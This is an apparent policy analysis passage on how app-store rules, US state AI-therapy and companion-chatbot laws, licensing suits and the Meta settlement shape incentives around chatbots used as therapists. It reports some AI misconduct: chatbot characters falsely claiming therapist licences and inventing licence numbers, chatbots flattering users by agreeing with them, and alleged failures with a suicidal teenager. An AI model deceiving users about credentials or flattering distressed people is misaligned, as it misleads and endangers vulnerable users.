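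Google has a separate rule, *AI-Generated Content*, for apps in which a chatbot is a central feature, including both ChatGPT and therapy chatbots. It requires developers to prevent prohibited output and let users report offensive replies without leaving the app. User reports probably catch few therapeutic failures, because someone whose chatbot has agreed that her sister is selfish has no reason to report it.

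### A small therapy app and ChatGPT

In December 2025, the App Store listed *AI Therapist*, a free chatbot offered to help people "overcome anxiety, depression, and insomnia" using principles from cognitive behavioural therapy. Its seller, an individual, listed it under Health & Fitness, and 27 people had rated it. By June 2026, *ChatGPT* had 8.3 million ratings on the App Store. OpenAI listed it under Productivity but invited people in the description to "Talk through a tough situation".

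The table applies the main rules to both, assuming for the Google rows that each is also on Google Play.

| Rule | What triggers it | AI Therapist | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's closer review | Being a medical app | Likely to apply | Doubtful |
| Apple's rule that a legal entity, not an individual, should submit the app | Providing health care, or requiring sensitive information | Arguably broken | Met |
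| Apple's device declaration | Health category, or "frequent" medical information | Must answer | Need not answer |
| Apple's consent rule for sharing personal data with third-party AI | Sending the data to another company's model | Applies if the developer rents its model | Not triggered by OpenAI's own model |
| Google's health disclaimer | Health features or information | Applies | Probably applies, since OpenAI promotes ChatGPT for health questions |
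| Google's reporting tool | A chatbot as a central feature | Applies | Applies |

None of the requirements in the table depend on how many people use the app as a therapist. ChatGPT could have far more depressed users than AI Therapist and still face fewer requirements.

A developer can also reword its claims without changing its chatbot. Slingshot's June 2025 listing, preserved in AppFollow's *Ash*, called the product "Ash - AI Therapy" and "the first AI designed for therapy". A year later, AppFollow recorded the name as "Ash - AI for Mental Health" and the purpose as "mental health and emotional support". Slingshot may have had reasons other than app-store rules for the new wording, such as state laws or the FDA. The app stayed in the Health & Fitness category, so Slingshot would still have to answer Apple's question about medical devices.

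Satisfying a sceptical reviewer is probably the most expensive part of following app-store rules for a small developer. In *App Rejected for Diabetes Risk Assessment*, a post on Apple's developer forum, a developer complains that Apple kept rejecting an app that estimates diabetes risk and asked for approval from health regulators in every country where it would be sold. The developer had already added disclaimers and references to research. This is only one side of one dispute. Anyone can ask ChatGPT about the same risk, however, and OpenAI has lawyers to deal with a reviewer's questions.

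But small apps don't always get that scrutiny. AI Therapist's description advertised "no premium subscriptions", while the same listing offered one for $5.99 a month. Apple forbids misleading descriptions from any developer, and a reviewer could have spotted this one by reading the listing.

### Age ratings

Under *Set an app age rating*, Apple bases an app's rating on the developer's own answers about how often various kinds of content appear. Google Play also relies on a developer questionnaire, according to Capgo's *App Store age ratings guide*.

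Apple's *Age ratings values and definitions* rates apps with health or wellness topics at least 9+. "Infrequent" medical or treatment information raises the minimum to 13+, and "frequent" information to 16+. Apple has told developers to count chatbot output toward an app's rating, according to PPC Land's *Apple updates App Store age ratings system with granular controls*. This is the closest either store comes to a rule based on use, because a chatbot's output depends on what people ask it.

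OpenAI's answer for ChatGPT is "infrequent". That is defensible if frequency means the share of all replies, since most people use ChatGPT for other things, but harder to defend if it means how many users encounter such information. In January 2026, 230 million people a week, roughly a quarter of ChatGPT's users, were asking it health and wellness questions, though some of those questions concerned diet or exercise, which Apple counts separately. If OpenAI answered "frequent", ChatGPT would get a 16+ rating and OpenAI would have to make the device declaration. The declaration would cost almost nothing, but the higher rating could lose it some users aged 13 to 15, because parents can use Apple's controls to block apps rated above their child's age.

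Some makers of therapy apps have chosen very low age ratings. AI Therapist was rated 4+, the lowest available, although it offered help during panic attacks. Common Sense Media's *AI Mental Health Apps* found that Youper, a chatbot designed for adults, was rated 9+. Apple requires developers to raise an app's rating if its terms set a higher minimum age, so at least some of these ratings should have been easy to correct.

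Bernard and Hendrix report that the states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 count ChatGPT's 12+ and 13+ age ratings among the measures that created a "façade of safety". ChatGPT has two ratings because Apple rates apps with infrequent medical information 12+ on its older systems and 13+ on systems released since 2025.

The states treat the rating as a statement to parents. OpenAI supplied the answers on which it was based and could have chosen a higher rating. Apple's *Design safe and age‑appropriate experiences for your apps and games* describes a rating as the "recommended minimum age", which a parent could easily take as reassurance. Iowa, one of the eight states, had already sued TikTok over content it called "mislabeled as safe for kids", according to the Iowa Attorney General.

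OpenAI can reply that it answered Apple's questions correctly and that Apple calculated the rating. A 13+ rating also doesn't promise that every conversation will be safe for a thirteen-year-old. In response to the suits, OpenAI said it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). The states will probably need to show that OpenAI's answers were false, or that it knew the rating would mislead parents.

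A rating also does little if nobody checks the user's age. The Florida Attorney General alleged in June 2026 that ChatGPT had tens of thousands of users under 13 in that state. Utah, Texas and Louisiana passed laws in 2025 that would make app stores check users' ages, get a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app, and tell developers each user's age group. A federal judge blocked the Texas law that December on free-speech grounds. California's milder law, due to start in January 2027, has the device's owner enter an age at setup and the operating system pass an age bracket to apps.

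Such laws would make it much harder for OpenAI to argue that it didn't know a user was fifteen, but OpenAI wouldn't learn from them that she was depressed. A parent who approves ChatGPT for homework also allows the child to use it for conversations at 2 a.m. The laws also don't limit what adults can discuss with it.

### What a store would lose by acting

Apple and Google earn money from subscriptions bought inside apps. Apple's standard commission has long been 30% in a subscription's first year and 15% after that, though court rulings and new laws let developers avoid or reduce it in some places. At the standard rate, someone who buys ChatGPT Plus for $19.99 a month through the App Store brings Apple about $72 in the first year. If a million people did so, Apple would lose about $72 million by removing ChatGPT and would anger people who use the free version, whereas it would lose almost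 nothing by removing AI Therapist.

Google also has a weaker reason not to see ChatGPT as health care. Its policy says that payments for regulated clinical services should not go through Google Play's billing system, so Google might earn no commission on a subscription that counted as therapy. But Google is unlikely to classify a whole ChatGPT subscription as therapy just because some subscribers use it that way.

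Apple and Google also compete with OpenAI. Google makes Gemini, and Digital Watch's *New guidelines by Apple curb how apps send user data* reports that Apple introduced its consent rule for third-party AI shortly before a planned new version of Siri that would rely partly on Gemini. Either company could gain from making a rival's chatbot less convenient, but a general rule against therapeutic use would also restrict Gemini, and a rule aimed only at ChatGPT would invite an antitrust complaint.

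Removing ChatGPT from the App Store wouldn't stop people from using it as a therapist either, because it also works in a web browser. In its guidelines, Apple tells developers who dislike its rules that "there is always the open Internet". A subscriber could keep talking to ChatGPT there and pay OpenAI directly, and Apple would lose its commission. A little-known therapy app depends much more on people finding it in the store, so the threat of removal is more serious for its developer.

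In 2020 Apple removed the hugely popular game Fortnite after its developer bypassed Apple's payment system, but that dispute was about Apple's own revenue. Neither Apple nor Google appears to have publicly removed or re-rated a general-purpose assistant because people used it for therapy.

Two therapy apps, Earkick and Youper, disappeared in April 2026 while Common Sense Media was testing them. Earkick vanished from the App Store, and Youper vanished from both stores shortly after Common Sense Media had sent the companies its preliminary findings. Together the apps had reported more than 3 million users, who got no notice and no referral to other care. Nobody has publicly explained either disappearance. Youper's developer may well have withdrawn the app, since two rival stores would be unlikely to remove it at almost the same moment.

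### User-made therapists

Some chatbot companies run their own catalogues of characters. On Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio, users create characters by writing a name and a short description, and the company's model writes the character's replies. The company decides which characters to host, recommend and remove, much as Apple does with apps.

In June 2025 a coalition led by the Consumer Federation of America complained about therapist characters on Character.AI and Meta's platform in *In re Unlicensed Practice of Medicine and Mental Health Provider Impersonation* (2025). The coalition reported that a Character.AI character introduced as "a licensed CBT therapist" had 46 million interactions, while Meta's most popular equivalent had 2 million. When the coalition tested a Meta character, it claimed to be licensed in Washington DC, New York and Maryland, and then in 33 other jurisdictions.

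In one test, the coalition created a character and described it as an unlicensed therapist. The character still told a user that it was licensed in North Carolina and gave a licence number. The state's register had no such licence. Because the description had said the opposite, the false claim came from Character.AI's model, and the company can't convincingly blame its users for it.

Both companies' terms appeared to prohibit these characters. Meta barred people from using its AIs to solicit professional advice, and Character.AI barred content that sought to provide medical advice. Yet Character.AI did more than tolerate the characters. After the testers stopped using the site, it sent them emails promoting ten different therapist characters.

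According to Consumer Federation of America's *Consumer Advocates Demand Investigation into Blatant Deception by AI Companies* (2025), the complaint, supported by 22 other groups, asked state attorneys general, licensing boards and the Federal Trade Commission to investigate. It cited ChatGPT as a better example because the chatbot did not claim a licence or promise confidentiality. It also noted that Character.AI already blocked certain characters, including Superman and Adolf Hitler, so the company could have blocked characters posing as licensed therapists too. Doing so would have lost Character.AI some visitors, because therapist characters bring people to the site, whereas OpenAI can correct a false claim about credentials and keep the conversation going.

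Before the complaint, Character.AI had added a warning to its leading therapist character saying that the character was not a real person or licensed professional, but the warning was in small type and disappeared after the first few messages. The largest changes since then concern users' ages. Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chats in November 2025, and Meta announced in January 2026 that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters. Adults could still find therapist characters on Character.AI in 2026, when Hengesbach and Winters ran their tests.

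Apple's guidelines ban false information in apps, even under a label such as "for entertainment purposes", and make developers responsible for chatbots offered inside their apps. Apple could therefore tell Character.AI to stop its characters from claiming licences they don't have, without deciding whether the conversations count as therapy. There is no public sign that Apple has done so.

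## State laws on AI therapy and unlicensed practice

State laws prohibit people from falsely claiming to be licensed therapists and, generally, from practising without a licence. Legislators wrote those rules for people, and since 2025 they have been passing separate ones for chatbots. Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) lists about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states in 2026.

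AI-therapy laws restrict chatbots that provide mental-health care or claim to. Companion-chatbot laws require crisis procedures and disclosures for chatbots that can keep up a relationship with a user. OpenAI sells ChatGPT as neither a therapist nor a companion, but a woman who talks to it about her panic attacks may be getting something close to both. It is therefore often unclear which of these laws OpenAI has to follow.

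### What triggers a therapy law

| What triggers the law | State | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Offering therapy | Illinois, Rhode Island, Vermont | Have a licensed person conduct it |
| Claiming to provide professional care, or programming a system specifically to provide it | Nevada | Avoid both |
| Advertising an AI system as a mental-health professional | Tennessee | Drop the claim |
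| Operating a mental-health chatbot | Utah | Disclose that it is AI, protect users' data and limit ads |

Suppose a start-up sells a chatbot for depression as "your AI therapist". In Tennessee it could probably comply by changing its advertising. In Nevada that wouldn't be enough, because the state also bans systems "specifically programmed" to do what would count as professional care if a person did it. In Illinois the start-up would need a licensed human to conduct the therapy, which defeats the purpose of the product. In Utah it could keep selling the chatbot as therapy if it followed the rules on disclosure, data and ads.

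Nevada's ban probably doesn't cover ChatGPT. OpenAI trains it to respond to distressed users, but also to write code and plan holidays, so it is hard to call the product "specifically programmed" for care.

Utah's definition could cover more, because it includes chatbots that a reasonable person would believe can provide therapy, even if the maker never claims that they can. Many people believe this about ChatGPT, though OpenAI could argue that a reasonable person would not. Utah also has a safe harbour, which protects companies from some liability. To qualify, a company must write a safety policy, file it with the state and follow it. Rinehart (2025), in *Illinois Bans AI Therapy. Questions about Enforcement Remain*, presents Utah's approach as an alternative to prohibition that allows companies to innovate.

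Published counts of state "bans" differ partly because they use different criteria. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counts at least eight states with laws aimed at mental-health bots. Its list leaves out Colorado and adds Utah and Delaware.

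Utah has a law on AI therapy, but it isn't a ban. Tennessee's law may not count as a ban either, because a company can comply without changing its chatbot. If a ban means that a company may not provide the service, whatever it calls it, the clearest examples are Illinois, Rhode Island and Vermont, followed closely by Nevada.

Colorado's companion-chatbot law restricts claims to be a mental-health professional, health care provider, dietitian or attorney. On that law alone, Colorado is closer to Tennessee than to Illinois. Maine is on both lists, and Tobey and colleagues group its law with others about bots that are designed for mental-health care or claim to provide it.

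### The Illinois ban

In August 2025, Illinois enacted the *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, which defines therapy as services "provided to diagnose, treat, or improve an individual's mental health" or behavioural health. No person or company may "provide, advertise, or otherwise offer" these services to the public in Illinois, including through internet-based AI, unless a licensed professional conducts them.

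To decide whether a chatbot breaks this rule, the state's licensing department would have to answer four questions:

1. Is the service meant to diagnose, treat or improve someone's mental health?
2. Does the company provide, advertise or offer it to the public in Illinois?
3. Does a licensed individual conduct it?
4. Does an exception apply?

A company can't meet the Illinois Act's licensing requirement by getting its chatbot licensed, because only an individual can hold a licence. FDA clearance wouldn't help either, because the Act exempts religious counselling, peer support and some self-help materials, but not cleared medical devices. A start-up could therefore prove in a clinical trial that its chatbot relieves depression, obtain FDA authorisation, and still face a fine for offering it in Illinois without a licensed therapist.

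The Act also limits what licensed therapists can do with AI. They may use it for scheduling, billing and notes, with the client's written consent if it records or transcribes the session. They may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients or detect their emotions. So a therapist in Chicago can't give her patient a chatbot to practise with between sessions, even if she reads every message. If the Act doesn't cover ChatGPT, the same patient can use it with no therapist reading the messages.

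#### The case that ChatGPT is covered

The Act lists "provide" separately from "advertise", which suggests that a company can break the law without advertising therapy. To "improve" someone's mental health is also an easy standard to meet. If ChatGPT helps a man question the thought that he has ruined everything, and he feels better, it has arguably improved his mental health.

The rest of the Act supports a broad reading. Its stated purpose includes protecting people from "unregulated artificial intelligence systems". Its definition of therapeutic communication includes "offering emotional support, reassurance, or empathy" to someone in distress, which fairly describes what ChatGPT does for many users. The exception for peer support doesn't help OpenAI, because it covers people who have had mental-health or addiction problems themselves.

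OpenAI's public statements would also help Illinois. The company has called ChatGPT a supportive space for processing feelings and paid clinicians to help test how well chatbots support people under stress. A lawyer for the state could argue that OpenAI provides this support on purpose and merely avoids calling it "therapy".

#### The case that it isn't

The phrase "provided to diagnose, treat, or improve" can refer to a service's purpose rather than its effect. OpenAI provides ChatGPT to help with almost any task. If every service that happened to improve someone's mental health counted as therapy, gyms and choirs in Illinois would need a licensed therapist to operate. Rinehart raises the same problem with more plausible examples, such as meditation apps and mood-tracking journals, and calls the Act's application to ChatGPT murky.

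The passage about empathy is weaker evidence than it looks, because it is part of the Act's definition of therapeutic communication, while the ban on companies depends on the separate definition of therapy. The Act defines therapeutic communication as taking place "in a clinical or professional setting" and uses the term to limit what licensed therapists may delegate to AI.

OpenAI's best argument is probably that ChatGPT falls under the exception for publicly available self-help materials and educational resources, which applies as long as they "do not purport to offer" therapy. ChatGPT is available to the public, and OpenAI doesn't claim that it offers therapy. It's less clear whether a chatbot counts as "materials". Unlike a workbook on panic attacks, which gives every reader the same exercises, ChatGPT asks users about their own attacks and changes its advice. The law firm HeplerBroom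 assumes that an AI system can qualify, since it advises anyone providing one for self-help to make sure it doesn't claim to provide therapy.

But if every chatbot that doesn't claim to offer therapy is exempt, the word "provide" adds almost nothing to the Illinois ban. A company could comply by choosing its words carefully, and the ban would differ little from Tennessee's advertising rule. The legislators presumably wanted more than that, given how broadly they wrote the ban.

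ChatGPT is probably outside the Act. Courts tend to give a narrow reading to laws that impose penalties, and a literal reading of this one produces strange results. For example, it seems to stop psychiatrists from offering therapy, because the definition of a licensed professional excludes physicians. OpenAI would have a much weaker argument if it advertised ChatGPT as a way to treat anxiety, so it has a good reason not to.

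A free-speech challenge could narrow the Act further. Rinehart pointed to *Chiles v. Salazar*, in which a counsellor challenged Colorado's ban on conversion therapy for minors. In March 2026 the Supreme Court sided with her, treating her talk therapy as speech and objecting that the state had allowed one viewpoint and forbidden another. Illinois's law restricts who may offer therapy without favouring a viewpoint, so the ruling helps OpenAI only partly.

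### What a fine would mean

Illinois can fine a company up to $10,000 per violation. With annualized revenue of about $50 billion, OpenAI takes in that much about every six seconds. The maximum fines in Nevada ($15,000) and Utah ($2,500) are no greater deterrent.

The Illinois Act doesn't define what counts as one violation. The department might count the whole product as one violation, or it might count each user or each conversation. The table assumes that 2 million people in Illinois use ChatGPT (an invented figure) and that 10% of them seek emotional support, as in the earlier estimates. It also assumes that each of those 200,000 people has one such conversation a month.

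| What counts as a violation | Violations in a year | Maximum fine | Time OpenAI takes to bring in that much |
|---|---|---|---|
| The product | 1 | $10,000 | 6 seconds |
| Each user seeking support | 200,000 | $2 billion | 15 days |
| Each supportive conversation | 2.4 million | $24 billion | Nearly 6 months |

The department is very unlikely to impose the larger penalties. It must first hold a hearing and base the penalty on the degree of harm, and most people who use chatbots this way say it helped them.

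Whether OpenAI would change ChatGPT in Illinois depends on how much it earns there by allowing this use, not on its worldwide revenue. If 5% of the 200,000 users would leave when refused, and each brings in the worldwide average of $42 a year, allowing the use preserves $420,000 in annual revenue. If half of that is profit, 21 maximum fines would cancel the year's gain. American users probably bring in more than the average, but even if they bring in three times as much, 63 maximum fines would be enough.

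The Illinois law probably doesn't apply to ChatGPT, and a regulator with a doubtful case has little reason to take on one of the world's best-funded companies. These are better explanations for why OpenAI can ignore the law than the size of the fine. Even a small fine could matter a great deal if it established that ChatGPT provides therapy, because states with similar laws could then bring the same case.

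### The app that left Illinois

No state appears to have publicly fined the maker of a general-purpose assistant under an AI-therapy law. The Illinois ban led Ash to start blocking users there within about a week, while ChatGPT remained available. Ash's maker, Slingshot, was then marketing it as the first AI designed for therapy, so the company had little hope of using the self-help exception. Rinehart quotes the message shown to Illinois users, which said that the state was working out its policy and that "we’ve decided not to operate in Illinois" in the meantime.

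According to Rinehart, Governor JB Pritzker wanted the law to protect patients from unqualified AI products and to protect the jobs of behavioural health providers. Ash's departure serves both aims only if its former users went to human therapists or were better off with nothing.

No survey appears to have followed the people who lost access to Ash in Illinois. The nearest evidence is Slingshot's survey of people who lost access in the UK. If Illinois users responded similarly, about three ended up relying mainly on a general-purpose assistant for every one who relied mainly on a private therapist.

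That comparison is rough, partly because Slingshot ran the survey and partly because some of those who named a general-purpose assistant may have been using one all along. Illinois also has no equivalent of the National Health Service, so more people there might turn to a free chatbot. But switching took no effort in Illinois. Someone who lost access to Ash could describe the same problem to ChatGPT the same day, and OpenAI would gain some extra use without having advertised therapy.

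### The bill Newsom vetoed and the one he signed

California almost passed its own version of the Illinois law. State Senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 903 in January 2026 under the same name as the Illinois Act. According to CalMatters' *SB 903* (2026), an early version included civil penalties and would have barred anyone from providing, advertising or offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducted it.

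The final version of the bill, as given in GovBuddy's *SB 903* (2026), was narrower. It would have stopped companies from advertising or "otherwise purporting to offer" psychotherapy through companion chatbots, including by calling the chatbot a therapist. It defined psychotherapy as diagnosing or treating a disorder, and omitted the word "improve", which appears in the Illinois definition. Its definition of psychotherapeutic communication excluded general wellness guidance and left out emotional support and empathy, which the Illinois Act lists as examples.

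These changes would have made OpenAI's position much safer than it is in Illinois. The bill also explicitly allowed AI to recommend that someone with serious concerns talk to a licensed professional. It gave FDA clearance some value, because a cleared product that met federal health-privacy rules could have talked to patients without a professional approving each exchange.

The final bill would mostly have stopped companies from claiming that AI was a licensed professional, but its supporters had wider concerns. *SB 903* (2026), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, attributed people's reliance on "AI therapists" with no clinical oversight to an overburdened mental-health system and the spread of AI tools. That description fits people using ChatGPT at least as well as people using a chatbot presented as a therapist. Senator Padilla's office described AI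 as a tool for licensed professionals that "cannot be the professional itself".

The California Senate approved the final version of SB 903 by 40 votes to 0 and the Assembly by 74 to 1, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026). The vote and the veto alone don't show what he objected to. Much of the bill concerned how clinics and licensed therapists could use AI, so he may not have been defending chatbots. The veto probably changed little for OpenAI, which was already avoiding the claims that the bill would have banned.

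On the same day, Newsom signed AB 1979, which has two parts. One bars clinics, hospitals and doctors' offices from letting AI independently perform clinical work that requires a licence. It applies to a clinic that replaces a therapist with a chatbot, but not to a company that offers a chatbot directly to the public.

The other part concerns privacy. According to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), a business that offers a "health care chatbot" to help people manage their health information or a medical condition must follow California's medical-confidentiality law. That law restricts sharing medical information, selling it, and using it for marketing. A chatbot counts as a health care chatbot only if, among other things, its maker has "marketed" it as facilitating or supporting health services.

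ChatGPT Health may well meet that definition, because OpenAI promotes it as a place to connect medical records and ask about test results. The rest of ChatGPT probably doesn't. If a user uploaded her cholesterol results to Health and wrote about wanting to die in an ordinary chat, the cholesterol results could therefore get more legal protection. OpenAI would take on more duties if it sold a product for discussing depression and invited her to use it than if it let her bring up her depression unprompted.

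California also has AB 489, which since January 2026 has barred AI systems from using titles, letters after a name or phrases that wrongly imply a medical licence, according to Hooper Lundy's *California’s AB 489 Signed into Law*. A company can comply by training its chatbot to say that it isn't a therapist, and can then let the conversation continue.

### Companion-chatbot laws

Twelve states had passed companion-chatbot laws by September 2026. Tobey and colleagues report that those in New York, California and Hawaii are in force. Those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027 unless federal law displaces them first.

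These laws could affect OpenAI more than the therapy laws do, because most of them don't depend on a health claim. California's SB 243 covers chatbots that give human-like replies and are "capable of" meeting a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. ChatGPT is probably covered, because it remembers earlier conversations, has a "Friendly" style, and is used for more than productivity. The laws in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska are broader. They cover bots that simulate human conversation and interaction, with exceptions for business and other narrow uses.

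All twelve laws require companies to tell users that they are talking to AI and to have a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring people to help. Basic compliance costs OpenAI little, because ChatGPT already gives out crisis-line numbers. Tech Policy Press reported that California requires the disclosure only if there is reason to believe users could be misled into thinking they aren't talking to AI. Few ChatGPT users are likely to make that mistake.

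Colorado, Georgia and Oregon go further and require procedures for users who show repeated or severe signs of crisis. Oregon's law also requires the company to use clinical best practices to decide what the chatbot does next if someone keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after it has given crisis resources. That is the kind of conversation alleged in *Raine*, where OpenAI says ChatGPT directed Adam to help more than 100 times. A company whose chatbot only repeated a phone number would have trouble showing that it had met Oregon's standard.

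Ten of the laws add protections for minors, generally by requiring reasonable measures against encouraging emotional dependence and against features that maximise engagement, such as rewards for coming back. These provisions do not cover adults, even those who can no longer make a decision without a chatbot.

#### Connecticut's rule on capability

Unlike the therapy laws, Connecticut's law bars companies from offering minors a companion chatbot if it is reasonably foreseeable that the bot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. Tobey and colleagues report that these include "offering mental health services", with tightly defined exceptions.

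Under a rule like this, OpenAI can't protect itself just by avoiding the word "therapy". It knows that young people ask ChatGPT for help with their feelings, so it could hardly claim that it didn't foresee this use. It might argue that emotional support is not a mental-health service, or that one of the exceptions applies. Otherwise it would have to change what ChatGPT does for young users in Connecticut or keep them out. Because the law is blunt, it could also harm some young users. A fifteen-year-old who has told nobody else about her depression could find that the chatbot will no longer discuss it.

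California considered a similar rule in 2025, AB 1064, but Newsom vetoed it because he thought its prohibitions were broad enough to amount to a ban on children's use of conversational bots, according to DLA Piper (2025). Critics also objected that the bill would have required bots to give factually accurate answers and left companies and regulators to decide what was factual, according to Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025).

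Reactions to the two California bills are some of the best evidence of which rules the companies will accept. Tech Policy Press reported that TechNet, a trade group whose members include Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, thanked Newsom for vetoing AB 1064 and warned that the bill threatened access to crisis response and other valuable tools. OpenAI praised the signing of SB 243 for setting "clear guardrails". According to Newsday, Jim Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, told reporters that pressure from the industry had left SB 243 "basically a Nothing Burger".

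OpenAI may sincerely believe that SB 243 is the better policy, but it also had an incentive to prefer it. SB 243 requires disclosures and crisis procedures, most of which OpenAI already had, and allows the supportive conversations to continue. AB 1064 could have forced OpenAI either to stop offering ChatGPT to children or to prove that the chatbot wasn't capable of harming them.

### Who may sue

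In Illinois, only the licensing department can impose the Act's fines, and someone harmed by an unlicensed chatbot gets none of the money. California's SB 243 includes a private right of action, which lets people injured by a violation sue, so enforcement doesn't depend on an agency. They can ask for an injunction, damages of at least $1,000 per violation, and legal fees.

A thousand dollars is not much for one person, but lawyers can sometimes combine many claims. If 100,000 Californians could each show that the same violation had injured them, OpenAI would owe at least $100 million. Illinois would have to impose 10,000 maximum fines to reach that sum.

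An injury supports a claim under SB 243 only if it results from a violation of the law's rules, which concern disclosure, crisis procedures and minors. If a woman talks to ChatGPT about her anxiety for a year, gets steadily worse and never mentions suicide, OpenAI may have followed all of those rules. A man whose chatbot failed to address his suicidal messages has a better claim, but a court would still have to decide whether one failed reply means the company didn't maintain a proper procedure.

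SB 1119, which Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, adds protections for minors who use companion chatbots and requires independent child-safety audits. According to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), the law allows lawsuits by "[a] child who suffers an actual harm", or by a parent or guardian on the child's behalf. The audits could matter even more than the right to sue, because they may give a family's lawyer a record of which dangers the company knew about. But they also give the company a chance to show that it looked for those dangers and acted.

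SB 1119's right to sue does not help adults. The strongest of these rules therefore protect children, while most people who confide in ChatGPT are probably adults. Focusing on children is reasonable, since adults can decide for themselves whether to talk to a chatbot. It also means that OpenAI could meet much of its new legal duty by identifying users under 18 and treating them differently, without changing how it treats the adults who bring in most of its money.

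### Licensing claims in court

States can also use their existing licensing laws. Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, under these laws in 2026. The state alleges that a character on the site presented itself as a psychiatrist, told an investigator that it held a Pennsylvania licence and gave an invalid licence number. The coalition of consumer groups had found similar behaviour on Character.AI and Meta's platform the year before.

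A claim of unlicensed practice is attractive to a state because it is easy to prove. Officials can check a character's licence number against their own register, and they don't need to show that the character made anyone's depression worse. The company can reply that its characters are fictional and that it warns users about this. That defence is stronger for an obviously fictional character, such as a wizard, than for one that gives a licence number to someone who has just said he feels empty.

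In August 2025 the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, opened an investigation into whether Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio misled people by marketing chatbots as mental-health tools. His case would rest mainly on consumer-protection law, so the claims made to users matter as much as they do in Pennsylvania.

OpenAI can avoid most suits of this kind because ChatGPT doesn't normally claim to have a licence, and the company now forbids users from stating or implying that its AI holds professional credentials.

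In part of their complaint, the Raines accuse OpenAI of practising psychology without a licence. They argue that ChatGPT used open-ended questions and a clinician's style of empathy to change Adam's feelings and behaviour. California defines psychotherapy partly as using psychological methods to change feelings and behaviour that aren't working well for someone. The definition doesn't require the practitioner to claim to be a therapist, so the Raines could raise licensing without alleging a false credential.

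However, it requires a "professional relationship", which is probably the weakest point in the claim. Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork, and OpenAI never told him that he was its patient. The family would have to persuade a court that one side's behaviour can make a relationship professional. If so, a friend who asked perceptive questions could also need a licence, although a friend doesn't have the same conversation with millions of people or charge some of them $20 a month.

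The Raines brought this claim under California's unfair-competition law, which allows a court to order a company to stop a practice and return money, but not to pay damages for a death. OpenAI would therefore have to return little money, perhaps some subscription fees. An order to stop practising psychology without a licence could cost it far more, because it would have to work out which of its supportive conversations in California were still legal. No court appears to have ruled on the claim yet.

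## Which levers could change the incentives

OpenAI has changed how ChatGPT answers distressed people since families began suing it, but no statute or court order appears to have changed its decision to let them use the chatbot as a therapist. Lawmakers, courts, insurers and the companies themselves could all try to change that decision. A lever is credible if it passes four tests:

1. It changes a large term in the company's payoff, such as retained revenue or expected liability.
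2. It depends on how people use the chatbot, and not only on what the company calls it.
3. Someone has both the means and a motive to enforce it.
4. It does not mainly push users towards worse help.

Existing rules fail in different ways. When Illinois banned AI therapy, the therapy chatbot Ash left the state, but ChatGPT stayed. The maximum fine there equals about six seconds of OpenAI's revenue. Tennessee's law applies only if a company advertises its AI as a mental-health professional. Apple could act against a chatbot that encourages suicidal users, but it would lose commission by removing ChatGPT.

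The tests also conflict. Higher liability is the surest way to change a large term in the company's calculation, but it can make refusing users the cheapest option, and some of those users will have nobody else to talk to.

### What the Meta settlement changed

The best recent evidence that states can change a technology company's product comes from social media. On 26 August 2026, less than ten days into a trial in Oakland, California, Meta settled claims that Facebook and Instagram had harmed teenagers. It agreed to pay 52 attorneys general up to $17.1 billion and admitted no wrongdoing (Bansal and Hendrix, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, 2026). A separate deal with Texas brings the total to roughly $18 billion (JURIST, *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use*, 2026).

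About $12 billion of Meta's settlement is guaranteed, spread over ten years. Fortune (2026) called the deal a 1% tax in a headline. One percent of OpenAI's run rate would be $500 million a year, four times the $125 million in profit that OpenAI keeps by tolerating therapeutic use in the earlier illustration, where 5% of supported users would leave if refused. A settlement on Meta's scale could therefore outweigh the gain. But Meta owes the guaranteed money however it treats teenagers from now on, so those payments give it no reason to treat them better. Techopedia, citing Reuters, reported that Meta's shares rose 2.3% after the announcement, which suggests that investors had feared something worse.

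The limits on the product matter more for Meta's future conduct. EFF (2026), a digital-rights group that opposes the deal, lists them. By default, between midnight and 6 a.m., teenagers can use only messaging. They get two hours a day across both apps, with pauses after 60 and 90 minutes. The agreement lasts ten years, and states can enforce it in court.

The same limits would work badly on ChatGPT. A two-hour cap would hardly affect most people, since participants in the MIT and OpenAI trial averaged only five or six minutes a day. A night block would cut off someone who can't sleep at 2 a.m., when no therapist or friend is likely to answer. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, objects in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) that many chatbot bills copy ineffective measures from social media and risk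 cutting children off from useful tools. That objection seems right at least for night blocks.

The part of the settlement most worth copying ties some of Meta's obligations to what its rivals accept. Meta owes about $5 billion only if TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept equivalent duties and comparable payments, and its own time limits then become stricter. EFF complains that this gives the states a large financial reason to pursue those companies. A similar clause could be useful for chatbots, because a company that makes its product less flattering may lose users to a rival that doesn't. Suppose 5% of OpenAI's supported users would leave if only OpenAI changed, but 1% would leave if every large company did. If they all changed, OpenAI would have $50 million a year in revenue at risk instead of $250 million.

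Binding every chatbot would be harder than binding three video and messaging apps, since anyone with a good enough computer can download a model and run it at home. Even the Meta settlement allows for newcomers, since its industry-wide condition can lapse if a similar app gains at least 5 million teenage users who spend 30 minutes a day on it for four months in a row.

### Penalties and the right to sue

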